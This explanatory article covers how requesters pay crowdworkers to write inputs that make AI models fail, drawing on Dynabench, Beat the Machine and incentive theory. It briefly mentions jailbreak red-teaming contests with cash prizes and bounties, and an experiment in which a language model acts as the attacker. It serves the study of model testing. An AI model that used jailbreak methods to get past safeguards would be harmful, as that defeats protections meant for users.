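# Paying people to find model failures: incentive design in adversarial data collection

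## What is adversarial data collection, and what are people paid for?

Adversarial data collection is a way to gather examples for testing and training AI models. An organisation (the requester) pays people (the workers) to write inputs that make a particular model (the target model) give a wrong answer or produce harmful text. The workers usually see the model's output as they write, so they can try again when an attempt fails. In standard data collection, workers write examples of the same task without trying to make a model fail.

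Beat the Machine, a 2011 system that paid people for finding a model's errors, was a forerunner of adversarial data collection. The method spread from about 2019 in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, as researchers tried to learn where models misread text. AI companies later used it for red-teaming, the search for ways to make a model produce harmful or forbidden output.

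The payment rule matters because people tend to write what earns them money. Workers who are paid the same whether or not the model fails have little reason to look for hard cases. Paying extra for each failure gives them a reason, but it also encourages them to find one trick that works and keep reusing it.

### One task from start to finish

For *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues built a task on the interface of Dynabench, a web platform for collecting adversarial data. They recruited workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid jobs, and showed each one a passage, the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. Suppose the passage includes these lines: "The lighthouse opened in 1871. A keeper lived there until 1962, when coastguards automated its lamp."

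The worker writes a question, such as "From what year did the lamp run with nobody living there?", and highlights the correct answer, "1962", in the passage. The target model then selects its own answer from the passage, and the worker sees the result almost immediately. If the model answers "1871", it has failed. The worker writes five questions for each passage.

Software determines whether the model was wrong by comparing its answer with the one the worker highlighted. It computes a word-overlap score, F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the model's words that appear in the worker's answer and R is the share of the worker's words that appear in the model's answer. Kaushik and colleagues counted any score below 40% as a failure. If the worker highlighted "1962" and the model answers "1871", the answers share no words and the score is zero. If the model answers "1962, when coastguards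 automated its lamp", it is correct, but only one of its six words matches. P is then 1/6, R is 1, and F1 is about 29%, so the software records a failure and the worker receives a bonus.

Other tasks have no passage to highlight. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), the paper that describes the platform, suggests that when a model writes free text, the requester could ask the worker whether the reply is good enough. Either way, the verdict depends on the judgment of a worker who may earn more if the model is wrong.

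So in the last step, a validator, a second person with no stake in the example, checks it. Kaushik and colleagues sent about a fifth of the questions to a separate group of workers, who checked whether each question had an answer and whether the highlighted answer was right. If at least 20% of a worker's checked questions were bad, the researchers threw away everything that worker had written. Dynabench's rule is stricter and requires other people to verify every example on which the model failed. The Kaushik study, including pilots, took seven months, cost about $50,000, and yielded over 150,000 questions with answers, a third of them from workers who had no model to beat.

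### Why requesters took it up

Researchers had long measured progress with static benchmarks, fixed sets of test items with known answers, but models were reaching human scores on them faster and faster. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), the post that launched the platform, reported that models took about 18 years to match people on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Models passed human scores on ImageNet, a set of photographs, in about six years, and on GLUE, a collection of language tests, in about one. Once models score above people, a benchmark can no longer separate a good model from a better one, and researchers call it saturated.

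Models could also score well on many benchmarks without the skill being tested, because the data contained artifacts, which are regularities left over from the way people had written it. Meta AI gave the example of a well-known dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement (the hypothesis) follows from a given text. A model could do well on this dataset by looking only at the hypothesis.

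The gap appeared when people wrote examples meant to make the models fail. Kiela and colleagues pointed to Adversarial NLI, an inference dataset that workers wrote this way over three rounds. Models that scored 90% or more on the standard inference datasets scored no higher than 50% on its second and third rounds. The models were small by today's standards and the figures are dated, but they explain why the method was appealing at the time.

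Having workers write questions against a live model also deals with artifacts in a way that a fixed test cannot. If the model learns to answer "2" to every question that begins "how many", workers will notice within minutes and write questions with other answers. Once the requester trains the model on those questions, the workers have to look for another weakness.

Failures become scarcer as models improve, and someone has to pay for the attempts that find nothing. Meta AI's claim that the process "cannot saturate" is therefore too strong, even though a requester can always bring in a newer target model. In the later rounds of Adversarial NLI, fewer than one in ten attempts by crowdworkers produced a verified error. Kiela and colleagues put the cost of writing and validating one example at close to $1.00 for that dataset, against about $0.50 and $0.64 for two standard ones, and they expected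 the cost to rise from round to round. They were betting that each example would be worth more, partly because the resulting tests might stay useful for longer.

### Dynabench, then and now

Facebook's AI researchers opened Dynabench to the public in September 2020 with four English-language tasks: natural language inference, question answering, sentiment analysis (classifying a review as positive, negative or neutral) and hate speech detection. Collection runs in rounds. Workers write examples meant to fool the current target model, the requester trains a new model on those examples, and that model becomes the next target. The hate speech task went through this cycle four times, and the model's error rate fell over the rounds even as the examples became harder.

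People soon used the platform for other work. *Dynatask* (2022) introduced tools that let anyone set up a task from a short configuration file, with or without a model to beat. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) describes a contest in training language models on limited text, whose organisers used Dynabench only to collect submissions and display scores.

Facebook no longer runs Dynabench. The original code repository, Facebook Research's *dynabench*, now only directs visitors to MLCommons, an engineering consortium best known for benchmarks of computer hardware. When MLCommons announced its Dynabench working group, the platform had over 1,800 registered users and more than 500,000 examples. MLCommons later combined Dynabench and a related project in a single group on data-centric machine learning. In mid-2025, the group's page, MLCommons' *Data-centric ML*, still listed Dynabench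 as the platform behind its work and included finding a "sustainable funding model" among its objectives.

MLCommons maintains Dynabench and was still updating the code in October 2025, but it is less clear how much data is still collected there. In July 2026, Meta AI was still inviting visitors to write and validate examples on *DynaBench*, a page in its list of research tools. Two months later, the MLCommons website listed the working group but did not include Dynabench in its menu of benchmarks. The platform's lasting influence is probably the task loop, which later projects can run on any interface.

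### Three uses that need different examples

Requesters want failures for three purposes: to estimate how badly a model can fail, to build a benchmark for comparing models, and to supply training data. The same batch of examples rarely serves all three well. For example, a worker might discover that the target model misreads double negatives and write 200 questions that exploit this.

For a requester who wants to find the worst behaviour a determined person can draw out of the model, the first few of those questions are valuable and the rest are nearly worthless. The ideal sample is a small number of severe and distinct failures. Kiela and colleagues designed Dynabench around this worst case because they thought it mattered more than the average case for systems that deal with people in critical settings. Validators confirmed model errors on 35% of the examples in Dynabench's sentiment task,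 but people wrote those examples to fool the model, so the figure doesn't measure its error rate on ordinary reviews. A typical example was a glowing restaurant review in which the writer complains that it "stinks" not to be able to go back soon.

A benchmark has to be fair to models that did not exist when workers wrote it, and its mix of examples should resemble the task it represents. Two hundred double negatives would distort that mix. They would also lower the scores of the target model and its close relatives more than those of a model with different weaknesses. The abstract of a talk at the DADC Workshop, a 2022 meeting on dynamic adversarial data collection, argued for similar reasons that the method cannot produce usable static benchmarks. Kiela and colleagues acknowledged the risk but thought requesters could manage it by using several target models with different designs, and by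 testing new models on every past round as well as on good static datasets.

The 200 questions might be about right for training. A model needs many correct examples of a pattern to learn it, and repetition that would spoil a benchmark can help. Training also needs plenty of ordinary material. In one question-answering experiment that Kiela and colleagues cite, models trained only on adversarial questions got worse at ordinary ones, while models trained on both kinds maintained or slightly improved their performance on ordinary questions. Examples on which the model did not fail can also be useful for training, though someone looking for the worst case would discard them.

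### Forms of pay

Flat pay is a fixed sum for each completed task, whatever the model does. Kaushik and colleagues paid every question writer $0.75 for five questions. This took two to three minutes in pilots, so the rate was at least $15 an hour. Hourly pay removes the reason to rush and suits longer engagements such as Dynabench's hate speech task, whose organisers hired and trained analysts and gave them feedback throughout.

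A fooling bonus is extra pay for each example on which the target model fails. In the same study it was $0.15 a question, so a worker whose five questions all fooled the model earned $1.50, double the base pay. The requester also pays $0.15 in base pay for every question, whether or not it fools the model. If a fraction f of questions succeed, each model failure costs the requester 0.15/f dollars in base pay plus the $0.15 bonus. That is $0.60 with one success in three, $1.65 with one in ten, and $7.65 with one in fifty, not counting validators' pay. Under this scheme the requester bears most of the cost of a strong model. If the requester paid only the bonus, workers would bear that cost through lower earnings, and many would presumably leave as the model improved.

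A prize goes to the best entrants in a contest, and the others may get nothing. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported $300,000 in prize money for people who develop ways to jailbreak leading companies' models, meaning to get past the safeguards against forbidden output. Some contests offer recognition instead of cash, or in addition to it. Kiela and colleagues hoped that language enthusiasts would try to break models for a high place on a leaderboard, or for badges. DADC Workshop's *The DADC Shared Task* (2022) had teams submit 100 question-answering examples each through Dynabench, aiming to make the model fail on as many as possible. Like a fooling bonus, this kind of ranking rewards the raw number of failures, even when there is no cash prize.

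A pooled bounty is a fixed sum attached to one target or one kind of failure, which one finder wins or several share. If a requester offers $1,000 for wrong answers about dates, a lone finder gets all of it, but ten finders who share equally get $100 each. Each finder's reward shrinks as more people find the same kind of failure, so the hundredth person to think of dates has little reason to try. A fooling bonus, by contrast, pays the same amount for every copy of a trick.

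### Terms for judging what the money bought

The fooling rate is the share of submitted examples on which the target model fails. If workers submit 100 questions and the software marks the model wrong on 30, the rate is 30%. If validators confirm 24 of those failures, the verified fooling rate is 24%. The rate depends on both the workers and the model. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), an experiment with 20 rounds of collection, the rate stayed roughly level against a model the researchers left unchanged and fell against one they kept retraining. Kiela and colleagues expected expert linguists to reach higher rates than crowdworkers against the same model.

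An example is valid if it is a fair instance of the task and its recorded answer is correct. The question "Was the keeper lonely?" is invalid for the lighthouse passage because the passage does not contain the answer. Any answer the model returns will be counted as wrong.

Adversarial data can contain artifacts, just as standard data can. Suppose workers on an inference task learn that the word "not" causes the target model to make mistakes, and they use it mostly in statements that contradict the text. A model trained on their examples can then learn to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction, without using the text.

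Diversity is how much the collected examples differ from one another. Fifty questions that all ask for a year and differ only in the name of the building have very little diversity. Coverage is the share of the relevant kinds of failure that the examples include. If a requester cares about ten kinds, such as errors with dates, negation or sarcasm, and the examples include three, coverage is 30%. Examples that look diverse can still have low coverage. Fifty questions on fifty subjects, each in its own style, may look diverse but all test simple subtraction.

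Coverage is the harder of the two to pay for. The requester needs a list of the kinds of failure that matter to measure it, but much of the reason for hiring people is to find kinds nobody has listed yet.

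## How does a bonus for fooling the model change what workers do?

A bonus for fooling the model makes some kinds of question worth more to a worker than others. A worker who has found a question that the target model gets wrong can write another like it or look for a weakness that nobody has found yet. For a worker who cares only about money, the better choice is whichever earns more per minute.

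### The worker's choice

The bonus income from one kind of attack, in dollars per minute, is

b × p / t

where b is the bonus for each failure, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and t is the number of minutes an attempt takes.

A bonus for fooling the model can pay workers more for repeating a known trick than for trying a new idea. Kaushik and colleagues offered a bonus of $0.15 in their randomised trial. At that rate, a worker might know a trick that succeeds 60% of the time and takes half a minute to write up, which would earn 0.15 × 0.6 / 0.5, or $0.18 a minute on average. A new idea with a 20% chance of success that takes a minute and a half would earn 0.15 × 0.2 / 1.5, or $0.02 a minute. To match the trick, the bonus for the new idea would have to be nine times as large, or $1.35.

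Base pay can widen this gap when it is paid per question, but not when it is paid by the hour. Including the trial's base pay of $0.15 a question, the trick earns $0.48 a minute and the new idea earns $0.12. A worker who tries something new finishes fewer questions and so loses base pay as well as bonuses. The bonus for the new idea would now have to be $2.85 to match the trick.

Counting base pay and bonus, a failure costs the requester $0.40 if it comes from the trick and $0.90 if it comes from a new idea. A requester looking for unknown weaknesses would much rather pay $0.90 for a new one than $4.00 for ten copies of the trick. But the worker earns the same for every copy, so they have no reason to submit one new failure instead of ten copies.

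A new idea can also be an investment, because the worker can reuse it if it succeeds. Suppose it has a one-in-five chance of becoming a better trick, worth $0.24 a minute. Trying it costs the worker $0.24 in lost bonuses, and success would add $0.06 a minute from then on. On average, the attempt pays off only if the worker expects to continue for more than another 20 minutes. The requester can also make new ideas worth trying by weakening the old trick. If retraining the target model cuts the old trick's success rate from 60% to about 7%, that trick earns no more than the new idea.

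### Small bonuses and strong models

In practice the chance of success can be far lower than in this example. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to different ways of writing questions. Some had no model to beat, while others faced the best question-answering model then on Dynabench and earned a bonus for each failure that validators confirmed. The verified fooling rate was 0.63% without a model to beat and 1.86% with one, while the median time per question rose only from 57.2 to 61.5 seconds.

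At that success rate, a $0.15 bonus would be worth about 16 cents an hour. So small a sum probably didn't triple the fooling rate by itself. The workers who faced the model also had different instructions and could see its answers. Some may have overestimated their chances or simply wanted to win.

Instructions can change results even when no money is involved. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 earlier works and found incentives ranging from fixed payments and prize money to appeals to contribute to AI safety. They then gave an AI attacker different versions of the instructions. Attack success rates were higher with versions that included examples and lower with versions that defined the harm. Because the attacker was a language model, the experiment can't show how instructions and pay together affect people.

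Whether a bonus is worth pursuing also depends on what else the worker could earn in the same time. In the $0.15 scheme, a typical question took about half a minute, and a worker who spent twice as long on one would lose as much base pay as the whole bonus. The extra time would only break even if it raised the chance of fooling the model from zero to certainty. The scheme therefore favours tricks that take almost no extra time, and Kaushik and colleagues noted that the incentives encouraged workers to produce model-fooling questions quickly.

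*What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (2022) describes base pay of $2.00 a question, or roughly $15 an hour, plus $1.00 for fooling the model. An extra minute on a question costs the worker about $0.25 in lost base pay, so it is worth spending if it raises the chance of fooling the model by more than 25 percentage points. This assumes there is always another question to write. A worker who is about to run out of tasks loses less by taking longer.

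Some requesters pay only for success. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) paid $2.00 for a task of up to five questions, and a worker had to keep trying until the model failed. Workers succeeded on 59% of attempts against the weakest of three models and on 44% against the strongest. The average task took about nine minutes against the weakest model and more than eleven against the strongest, so hourly earnings fell from about $13.00 to $10.50.

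Each success against today's models may take much longer, and requesters have tried much larger bonuses. *IH-Challenge* (2026) reports a test where 127 people received base pay plus the chance of a bounty, usually $510, for a successful attack on a particular system and task. They succeeded less often against a more robust version of GPT-5-Mini than against the original but made more attempts per task, which suggests that a low chance of success need not put people off if the reward is large enough.

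### Paying for one part of a job

So far, questions have differed only in how quickly they earn money. But a useful example also has to be correct, natural and preferably new, and these qualities are harder to measure than whether the model failed. Economists have studied what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job.

The standard account is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). One of its examples is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics of that policy argue that teachers will spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Another example is a factory worker on piece rates (a fixed sum for each item). If the employer can count the items but can't easily judge their quality, the worker may produce more items but make them less well.

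In theory, a worker divides limited time and attention among the parts of a job according to the pay or satisfaction each part brings. When the employer raises the reward for one part, the worker gives up more by spending time on the others, and so shifts effort away from them. A bonus can therefore make the unmeasured work worse even though it doesn't penalize doing that work well.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also calculated how strong the incentive should be. If the worker doesn't mind risk and the employer can't measure the second part of the job at all, their formula comes down to

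best bonus rate = V₁ − d × V₂

The best bonus rate is V₁ − dV₂, where V₁ is the value to the requester of another minute of measured effort, V₂ is the value of a minute of unmeasured effort, and d is the number of unmeasured minutes that each extra measured minute displaces. Suppose another minute spent on fooling the model is worth $0.40 to the requester but takes half a minute away from making the question correct and natural, and that care is worth $0.60 a minute. The best bonus rate is then 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.60, or $0.10 a minute, which is a quarter of the $0.40. If care is worth $0.80 a minute or more, the requester shouldn't offer a bonus.

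In one version of their model, a fixed wage is always best. A homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but can't measure attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. Any bonus for punctuality draws all the builder's attention to the schedule. The parallel with adversarial data is fairly close, since a supposed failure is worthless as a test of the model if the recorded answer is wrong. But the result depends on the builder being willing to do some careful work without a bonus. A stranger writing questions online for $0.15 each may be less willing to do that than a builder who takes pride in the work.

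The same theory suggests dividing the job so that one person does the measurable work and another does the rest. Adversarial data collection already does this when a validator checks what the worker has written. Novelty is harder to delegate, because a validator can reject a repeated trick but can't make the worker think of a new one. Some requesters have therefore tried paying for novelty directly.

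Kerr had made a less formal version of the argument in 1975. In an updated reprint, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, Kerr (1995) wrote that people find out which activities earn rewards and then do them, or at least pretend to, "often to the virtual exclusion of activities not rewarded". In adversarial data collection, the requester rewards the number of model errors while hoping to learn where the model is weak. Workers can pretend to find errors by writing questions that have no clear answer.

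In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, Boettger and Greer (1994) replied that this is not always folly. Organisations often have to serve two conflicting goals, and a reward that seems inconsistent with one of them can still be sensible. A requester might pay for the raw number of failures to keep people trying, and rely on validators and instructions for everything else. This is reasonable if the validators and instructions are strong enough to offset the bonus. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide to paying participants in studies of how people make decisions with AI, recommends thinking critically about which behaviours a bonus should encourage, then running a pilot to see how people respond.

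### Four predictions

If workers respond to the bonus in the way the formula suggests, the data should show it in four ways.

A bonus for fooling the model should lead workers to repeat attacks that have worked, because a small variation takes less time than a new idea and is more likely to succeed. *Challenge AI Mind* (2018), which describes a system for testing AI with crowdworkers, gives an example from sentiment analysis. After finding a sentence that fools the model, a worker can replace "good" with "excellent" or "impressive" and keep fooling it. The clearest sign of this in a dataset would be a run of near-copies by one worker right after a success. These runs should stop when the requester retrains the model to resist them.

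Ambiguous questions should be common among the recorded failures. For the lighthouse passage, a worker might ask "In what year did life at the lighthouse change?" and highlight "1962", although "1871" is just as defensible. If such a question takes 15 seconds to write and the model chooses the other answer half the time, the worker earns $0.30 a minute, more than with the trick. If the requester paid the bonus only on failures that validators confirmed, the validators would have to reject 40% of these ambiguous failures to make them pay no better than the trick, and more than 93% to make them pay worse than the new idea. They could reject fewer if workers also lost base pay or future work for each rejection.

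In *Beat the AI*, the share of questions that people could answer fell from 88% with the weakest model to 83% with the strongest. This fits the prediction but is weak evidence for it, because a stronger model also pushes honest workers towards questions that are harder for people, and validators may fail to answer a question that is difficult but fair.

Different workers should drift towards the same easy errors. They see the model's answers immediately, so they can quickly learn which questions fool it, and because they face the same model, they may independently find the same trick. Their questions could still be more varied than standard data, since people who write ordinary questions fall into easy habits too. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo and colleagues found fewer questions beginning with "when" and "how" than in SQuAD, a widely used set of questions written with no model to beat. They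 also found more questions with "which", "where" and "why", which they took as a sign of greater diversity. A good test of the prediction would check whether variety shrinks as workers continue against the same model, as well as comparing their questions with standard ones.

A few workers will probably write most of the data, because those who find a good trick have more reason to stay. Imagine that ten out of 100 workers find the trick from the first example. Each works for four hours, and together they write 4,800 questions. The other 90 try new ideas for ten minutes each, write 600 questions between them, and leave. A tenth of the workers have then written 89% of the questions. The trick succeeds three times as often as a new idea, so if the requester keeps only the questions that the model fails, those ten workers' share rises to 96%.

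### The trouble with flat pay

Dropping the bonus would remove the financial reason to reuse a trick, but flat pay rewards speed. A worker who gets *a* dollars for a question that takes *t* minutes to write earns *a* / *t* dollars per minute, whether or not the question fools the model. Writing a question in 30 seconds instead of a minute doubles that rate.

Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, describe the same problem in labelling, where workers choose answers to questions written by someone else. Workers who earn a fixed sum per answer have a reason to guess when they are unsure, and spammers can earn money by answering at random. Shah and Zhou propose hiding some questions with known answers in the task. A correct answer to one of these multiplies the worker's pay, a skipped question leaves it unchanged, and a wrong answer reduces it to the minimum. This could work for validators,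 but it is less useful for people who write adversarial questions, because the requester has no known answer to a question the worker has just written.

Flat pay may also work partly because workers don't quite believe it is flat. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) asked 1,000 people on Mechanical Turk to find 20 spelling errors in an article for $0.50. They told some workers that finding a single error would guarantee payment. Among workers who had no bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer errors on average than those without it. Workers without the guarantee probably found more because they feared that the requester would reject poor work, which would deny them the payment and damage their approval rating.

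The same experiment gives some support to bonuses. Among workers without the guarantee, those who could earn an extra $1.00 for finding 75% of the errors that other workers had found caught 1.3 more errors on average than those with no bonus. Paying the extra dollar unconditionally led to about the same improvement, but it costs more because everyone gets the money. However, a spelling error is much easier to define than a useful model failure, so the proofreaders had little opportunity to earn the bonus in ways the requester didn't want.

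Money can also weaken other reasons for doing a task well. Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, argue that heavy reliance on pay leads people to take shortcuts and lose interest in the work. They cite a classic experiment with preschool children who already liked drawing. Children who expected a reward drew slightly worse pictures than the others, and drew less in their free time once the rewards stopped. The comparison is limited because Mechanical Turk workers come to the site to earn money, but some of them do enjoy trying to beat a model. In *WinoGAViL* (2022), a game in which players earned more for word associations that fooled an AI but people could still solve, one worker "liked the mental challenge", while another complained that thinking of a word sometimes took too long.

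Ho and colleagues concluded that a bonus improves quality only if it is large enough for workers to care about and more effort on the task leads to better work. They test the second condition by checking whether people who spend longer on the task do better. A requester could run the same check in a pilot before offering a fooling bonus. If workers who spend longer on each question don't find more verified failures, the bonus would probably reward luck or knowledge of a trick more than effort.

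## What did the first paid scheme for finding model errors get wrong?

In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) paid people on Mechanical Turk to find web pages that a classifier got wrong. They had to change the scheme three times after pilots showed that it rewarded the wrong thing. Their classifiers are long out of date, but the paper describes the designs that failed as well as the one they kept.

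### Errors nobody would notice

The study came out of online advertising. Companies don't want their ads to appear beside racist or pornographic pages, so an ad-safety firm might use a classifier to score each page for hate speech or adult content. The firm usually doesn't find out when the classifier misses a page of hate speech, whereas a bank that misses a fraudulent card payment eventually gets a complaint from the customer.

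Checking pages at random takes far too long, because less than 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech. Suppose the share is exactly 0.1% and the classifier mislabels 5% of hateful pages and 5% of harmless ones. A person who checked 20,000 pages would then find, on average, one missed case of hate speech and about 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier had flagged.

The usual shortcut is to check the pages the classifier is least sure about. This turns up more errors, but they are errors the firm could have expected, which Attenberg and colleagues called "known unknowns". They wanted to find "unknown unknowns", the mistakes a model makes with high confidence. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. The model can learn to tell the animals apart by colour,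 and it will then label a white dog a cat with high confidence.

*Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk* (Ipeirotis, 2011), a talk from the same year, described an earlier task in which workers searched the web for examples of rare content to train a classifier. Because nothing rewarded them for finding new content, after a while they sent in pages much like the ones already collected. The classifier did very well in tests on pages from that collection but failed on pages unlike them.

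### Four versions of the task

In the first version of Beat the Machine, workers earned 1 cent for every five web addresses they submitted and up to 50 cents for each page that the classifier got wrong. The bonus could therefore be 250 times the base pay of 0.2 cents a page, and workers earned almost nothing for attempts that failed. In the trial by Kaushik and colleagues, the base pay and the bonus were equal.

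Validators then labelled each page, and the worker earned the bonus if the validators' label differed from the classifier's. Validation took a few minutes to a few hours. In the meantime, workers couldn't tell whether they were doing well, so they couldn't learn which pages to look for.

The second version immediately showed workers the label the classifier had given a page and asked if they thought it was correct. A worker who disagreed could submit the page for provisional points, which became cash once a validator confirmed the error.

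Workers now went looking for false alarms, harmless pages that the classifier had flagged as hate speech. These are much easier to find than missed hate speech. In the example above, the classifier would flag about 1,000 harmless pages for every 19 that contained hate speech, so 98% of flagged pages would be errors. A worker would only have to find a flagged page. The firm cared far more about the hate speech it was missing, but it paid the same bonus for both kinds of error.

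Some workers also cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the classifier was wrong when it was right. The paper doesn't report how often this worked, but it wouldn't have to work often to be profitable. If validators mistakenly sided with the worker on one page in fifty, a 50-cent bonus would bring in an average of 1 cent a page, five times the base pay.

For the third version, Attenberg and colleagues split the task in two. One group of tasks asked only for offensive pages that the classifier had passed as harmless, and the other only for harmless pages that it had flagged. Workers found this easier to understand, and the requester could automatically reject many useless submissions, such as pages that the classifier clearly labeled as hate speech when the task asked for missed hate speech. The split can't have stopped all the cheating, because a worker could still submit a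 harmless page that the classifier had rightly passed and claim that it was hateful, and only a validator would catch that.

The fourth version tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence. Workers earned the full 50 cents for finding a mistake the classifier made with close to 100% confidence, and proportionally less for one made with 75% confidence. They also got a small bonus for a page that the classifier had labelled correctly but with little confidence, such as a hateful page with a 60% score.

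This rule may steer people toward confident mistakes less than it seems to, because those mistakes are usually rarer. Suppose the bonus is 50 cents times the confidence, and the classifier's confidence is accurate, so it is wrong on a quarter of the pages it scores at 75% and on one in a hundred at 99%. A worker who picks pages at random would earn an average of 9.4 cents per page at 75% and half a cent at 99%. The larger bonus only attracts workers who know of a gap in the classifier, such as a slur that is missing from its training data.

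### What the workers found

Attenberg and colleagues compared the final version with the standard check, stratified random sampling. Students inspected a sample with equal numbers of pages from each band of classifier scores. Such a sample contains more errors than a plain random one because it includes more pages that the classifier is unsure about. The students found errors on 9% of the pages for hate speech and 16% for adult content, compared with 27% and just over 25% of the pages that workers submitted to Beat the Machine.

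The comparison slightly favors the workers. They could see how the classifier labeled a page before deciding whether to submit it, so their 27% is a share of the pages they submitted, while the students' 9% is a share of all the pages they looked at. Perhaps more surprisingly, nearly three-quarters of the workers' submissions contained no error. Some workers may have wanted the small bonus for uncertain pages, and others were probably mistaken or hoping that a validator would make a mistake.

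Beat the Machine wasn't clearly cheaper either. Ipeirotis estimated that a student intern paid $15 an hour could label 200 websites in that time, at 7.5 cents each. At that rate, each hate-speech error would cost about 83 cents to find with stratified sampling and up to 79 cents with Beat the Machine, where the requester checks fewer pages but also pays the bonus. For adult content, the figures would be about 47 cents and up to 81 cents.

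The case for the scheme therefore rests on the kind of errors it found. The classifier had labeled a quarter of them harmless with 100% confidence, or roughly one submission in fifteen. By contrast, most of the errors in the stratified sample were on pages where the classifier was close to undecided. Attenberg and colleagues noted that finding one mistake among a good classifier's confident predictions might take millions of random checks. They didn't report how many workers took part or how many pages they submitted, so a few prolific people could account for much of the result.

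### Whether the errors had a pattern

Attenberg and colleagues tested whether the confident errors from Beat the Machine were unrelated oddities or came from whole areas that the classifier had never learned. They trained a new model on some of the errors and tested it on the rest. The new model had to separate the offensive pages that the classifier had passed from the harmless ones it had flagged. If the errors had nothing in common, training on some of them would not have helped with the others. The new model did well, and better than one trained and tested on pages from the stratified sample.

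They then swapped the test sets. The model trained on the workers' errors did poorly on errors from the stratified sample, and vice versa. This makes sense if the two methods reach different parts of the web. Stratified sampling mostly finds errors on ambiguous pages, such as a news report that quotes a racist slogan. Workers were finding kinds of page that the classifier had missed altogether, and training on one kind of error helps little with the other.

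The first of these tests is weaker than it looks, because near-copies would also pass it. Ipeirotis said in the talk that once people found a hole in the classifier, they kept probing it, and gave pornography in several languages as an example. Workers would be expected to repeat themselves this way when each copy earns the same bonus. If a worker submits forty such pages and thirty of them go into the training set, the new model will probably get the other ten right. The test can therefore show that errors share a pattern, but not how many patterns the workers found. A stricter version would leave all of certain workers' pages out of the training set and test the model only on those pages.

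### Severity without variety

Under confidence-weighted pay, the reward for a mistake doesn't depend on which mistakes have already been found. If the first pornographic page in an overlooked language earns 50 cents, so does the fiftieth, as long as the classifier is just as confident about it. The reward also reflects severity only through the classifier's confidence, not through how offensive a page is or how many others like it exist. Ipeirotis did plan to measure how common each new type of error was on the web and to pay more for the common ones.

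The talk also described a three-level reward. Workers would earn the most for a confident mistake that the requester couldn't have predicted, less for a confident mistake of a familiar kind, and the least for a page the classifier was already unsure about. Since the errors followed patterns, a second model could learn to predict them, and any error it failed to predict would count as new.

Whether this makes people look for new errors depends on how much more the top level pays than the middle one. In the earlier example, the top reward would have to be nine times the middle one for the new idea to be as attractive as the known trick. Ipeirotis gave neither the amounts nor a comparison of what workers submitted with and without the extra level.

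Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost published a longer journal version in 2015, and later accounts disagree about the reward it describes. Han, Dong and Demartini (2021), in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, say that pay was proportional to the size of the failure, as in 2011. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, say that it rewarded confident mistakes from diverse web addresses. Address diversity would be a loose measure of novelty, since pages from fifty different sites can all expose the same gap. The slides for Provost (2017), *So You've Built a Machine Learning Model… Now What?*, list $1 for beating the machine and a tenth of a cent if "the machine already knows". That phrase could mean that the requester already expected the error, in which case the scheme rewarded novelty very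 strongly, or simply that the classifier was right.

The same weakness appears when a program does the searching. Lakkaraju and colleagues wrote an algorithm that sorts inputs into groups and chooses which group to check next, partly based on where it has already found errors. Each confident error scores one point, minus the cost of checking. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, worked out the best strategy for this score on a set of cat and dog photos. Most of the first errors it found were striped cats near a cage. Boredom and the pursuit of easy money can't explain a program's repetition, so it must have come from the scoring rule and the way errors cluster.

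Bansal and Weld proposed scoring the whole set of errors by how much of the test data it helps explain. An input adds more to the score when the classifier is more confident about it and when it is more similar to the nearest error found so far. Suppose a classifier is fully confident about 100 inputs. Sixty of them are alike and share one weakness, and the other 40 share another. The first error from the larger group is worth 60 points, a second from that group is worth nothing, and the first from the smaller group is worth 40.

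Maurer and Bennette found a flaw in this score too. On all four datasets they tested, a search that checked the inputs where the classifier's confidence was lowest scored higher than Bansal and Weld's search. The simpler search found a larger number of easy mistakes, and the score gives credit for any mistake close to confident predictions, even if the mistake itself was a low-confidence prediction.

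They also objected to treating every confident error as a discovery. A classifier that is 65% confident should be wrong 35% of the time, so finding those errors may only confirm that its confidence is accurate. Their alternative subtracts a penalty when the errors leave much of the data far from any known mistake, and gives each error a reward of

log(1 / (1 − c))

where c is the classifier's confidence. A mistake at 99% is then worth 3.3 times as much as one at 75%, compared with 1.3 times under a strictly proportional bonus. At 100% the formula gives an infinite reward, so anyone who wanted to pay people this way would need a cap. Maurer and Bennette used it only to guide an algorithm.

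Others, including Vandenhof and Law (2019) in *Contradict the Machine*, have since combined workers and algorithms. The idea of unknown unknowns has also spread well beyond advertising. Ipeirotis told the NYU Center for Data Science about a system for detecting financial misconduct, in which analysts try to think of cases nobody has caught yet. Google Research's *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* used the term for blind spots in image generators. A confidence-weighted bonus is harder to apply to image generators, because they don't normally output a confidence score for whether a picture is harmless.

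Ipeirotis reported that the team could learn to predict the errors that workers found in the ad-safety classifier, but couldn't add them to the classifier without making it worse. The team instead had a record of where the classifier was likely to be wrong.

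## Does training on examples written to fool a model improve it?

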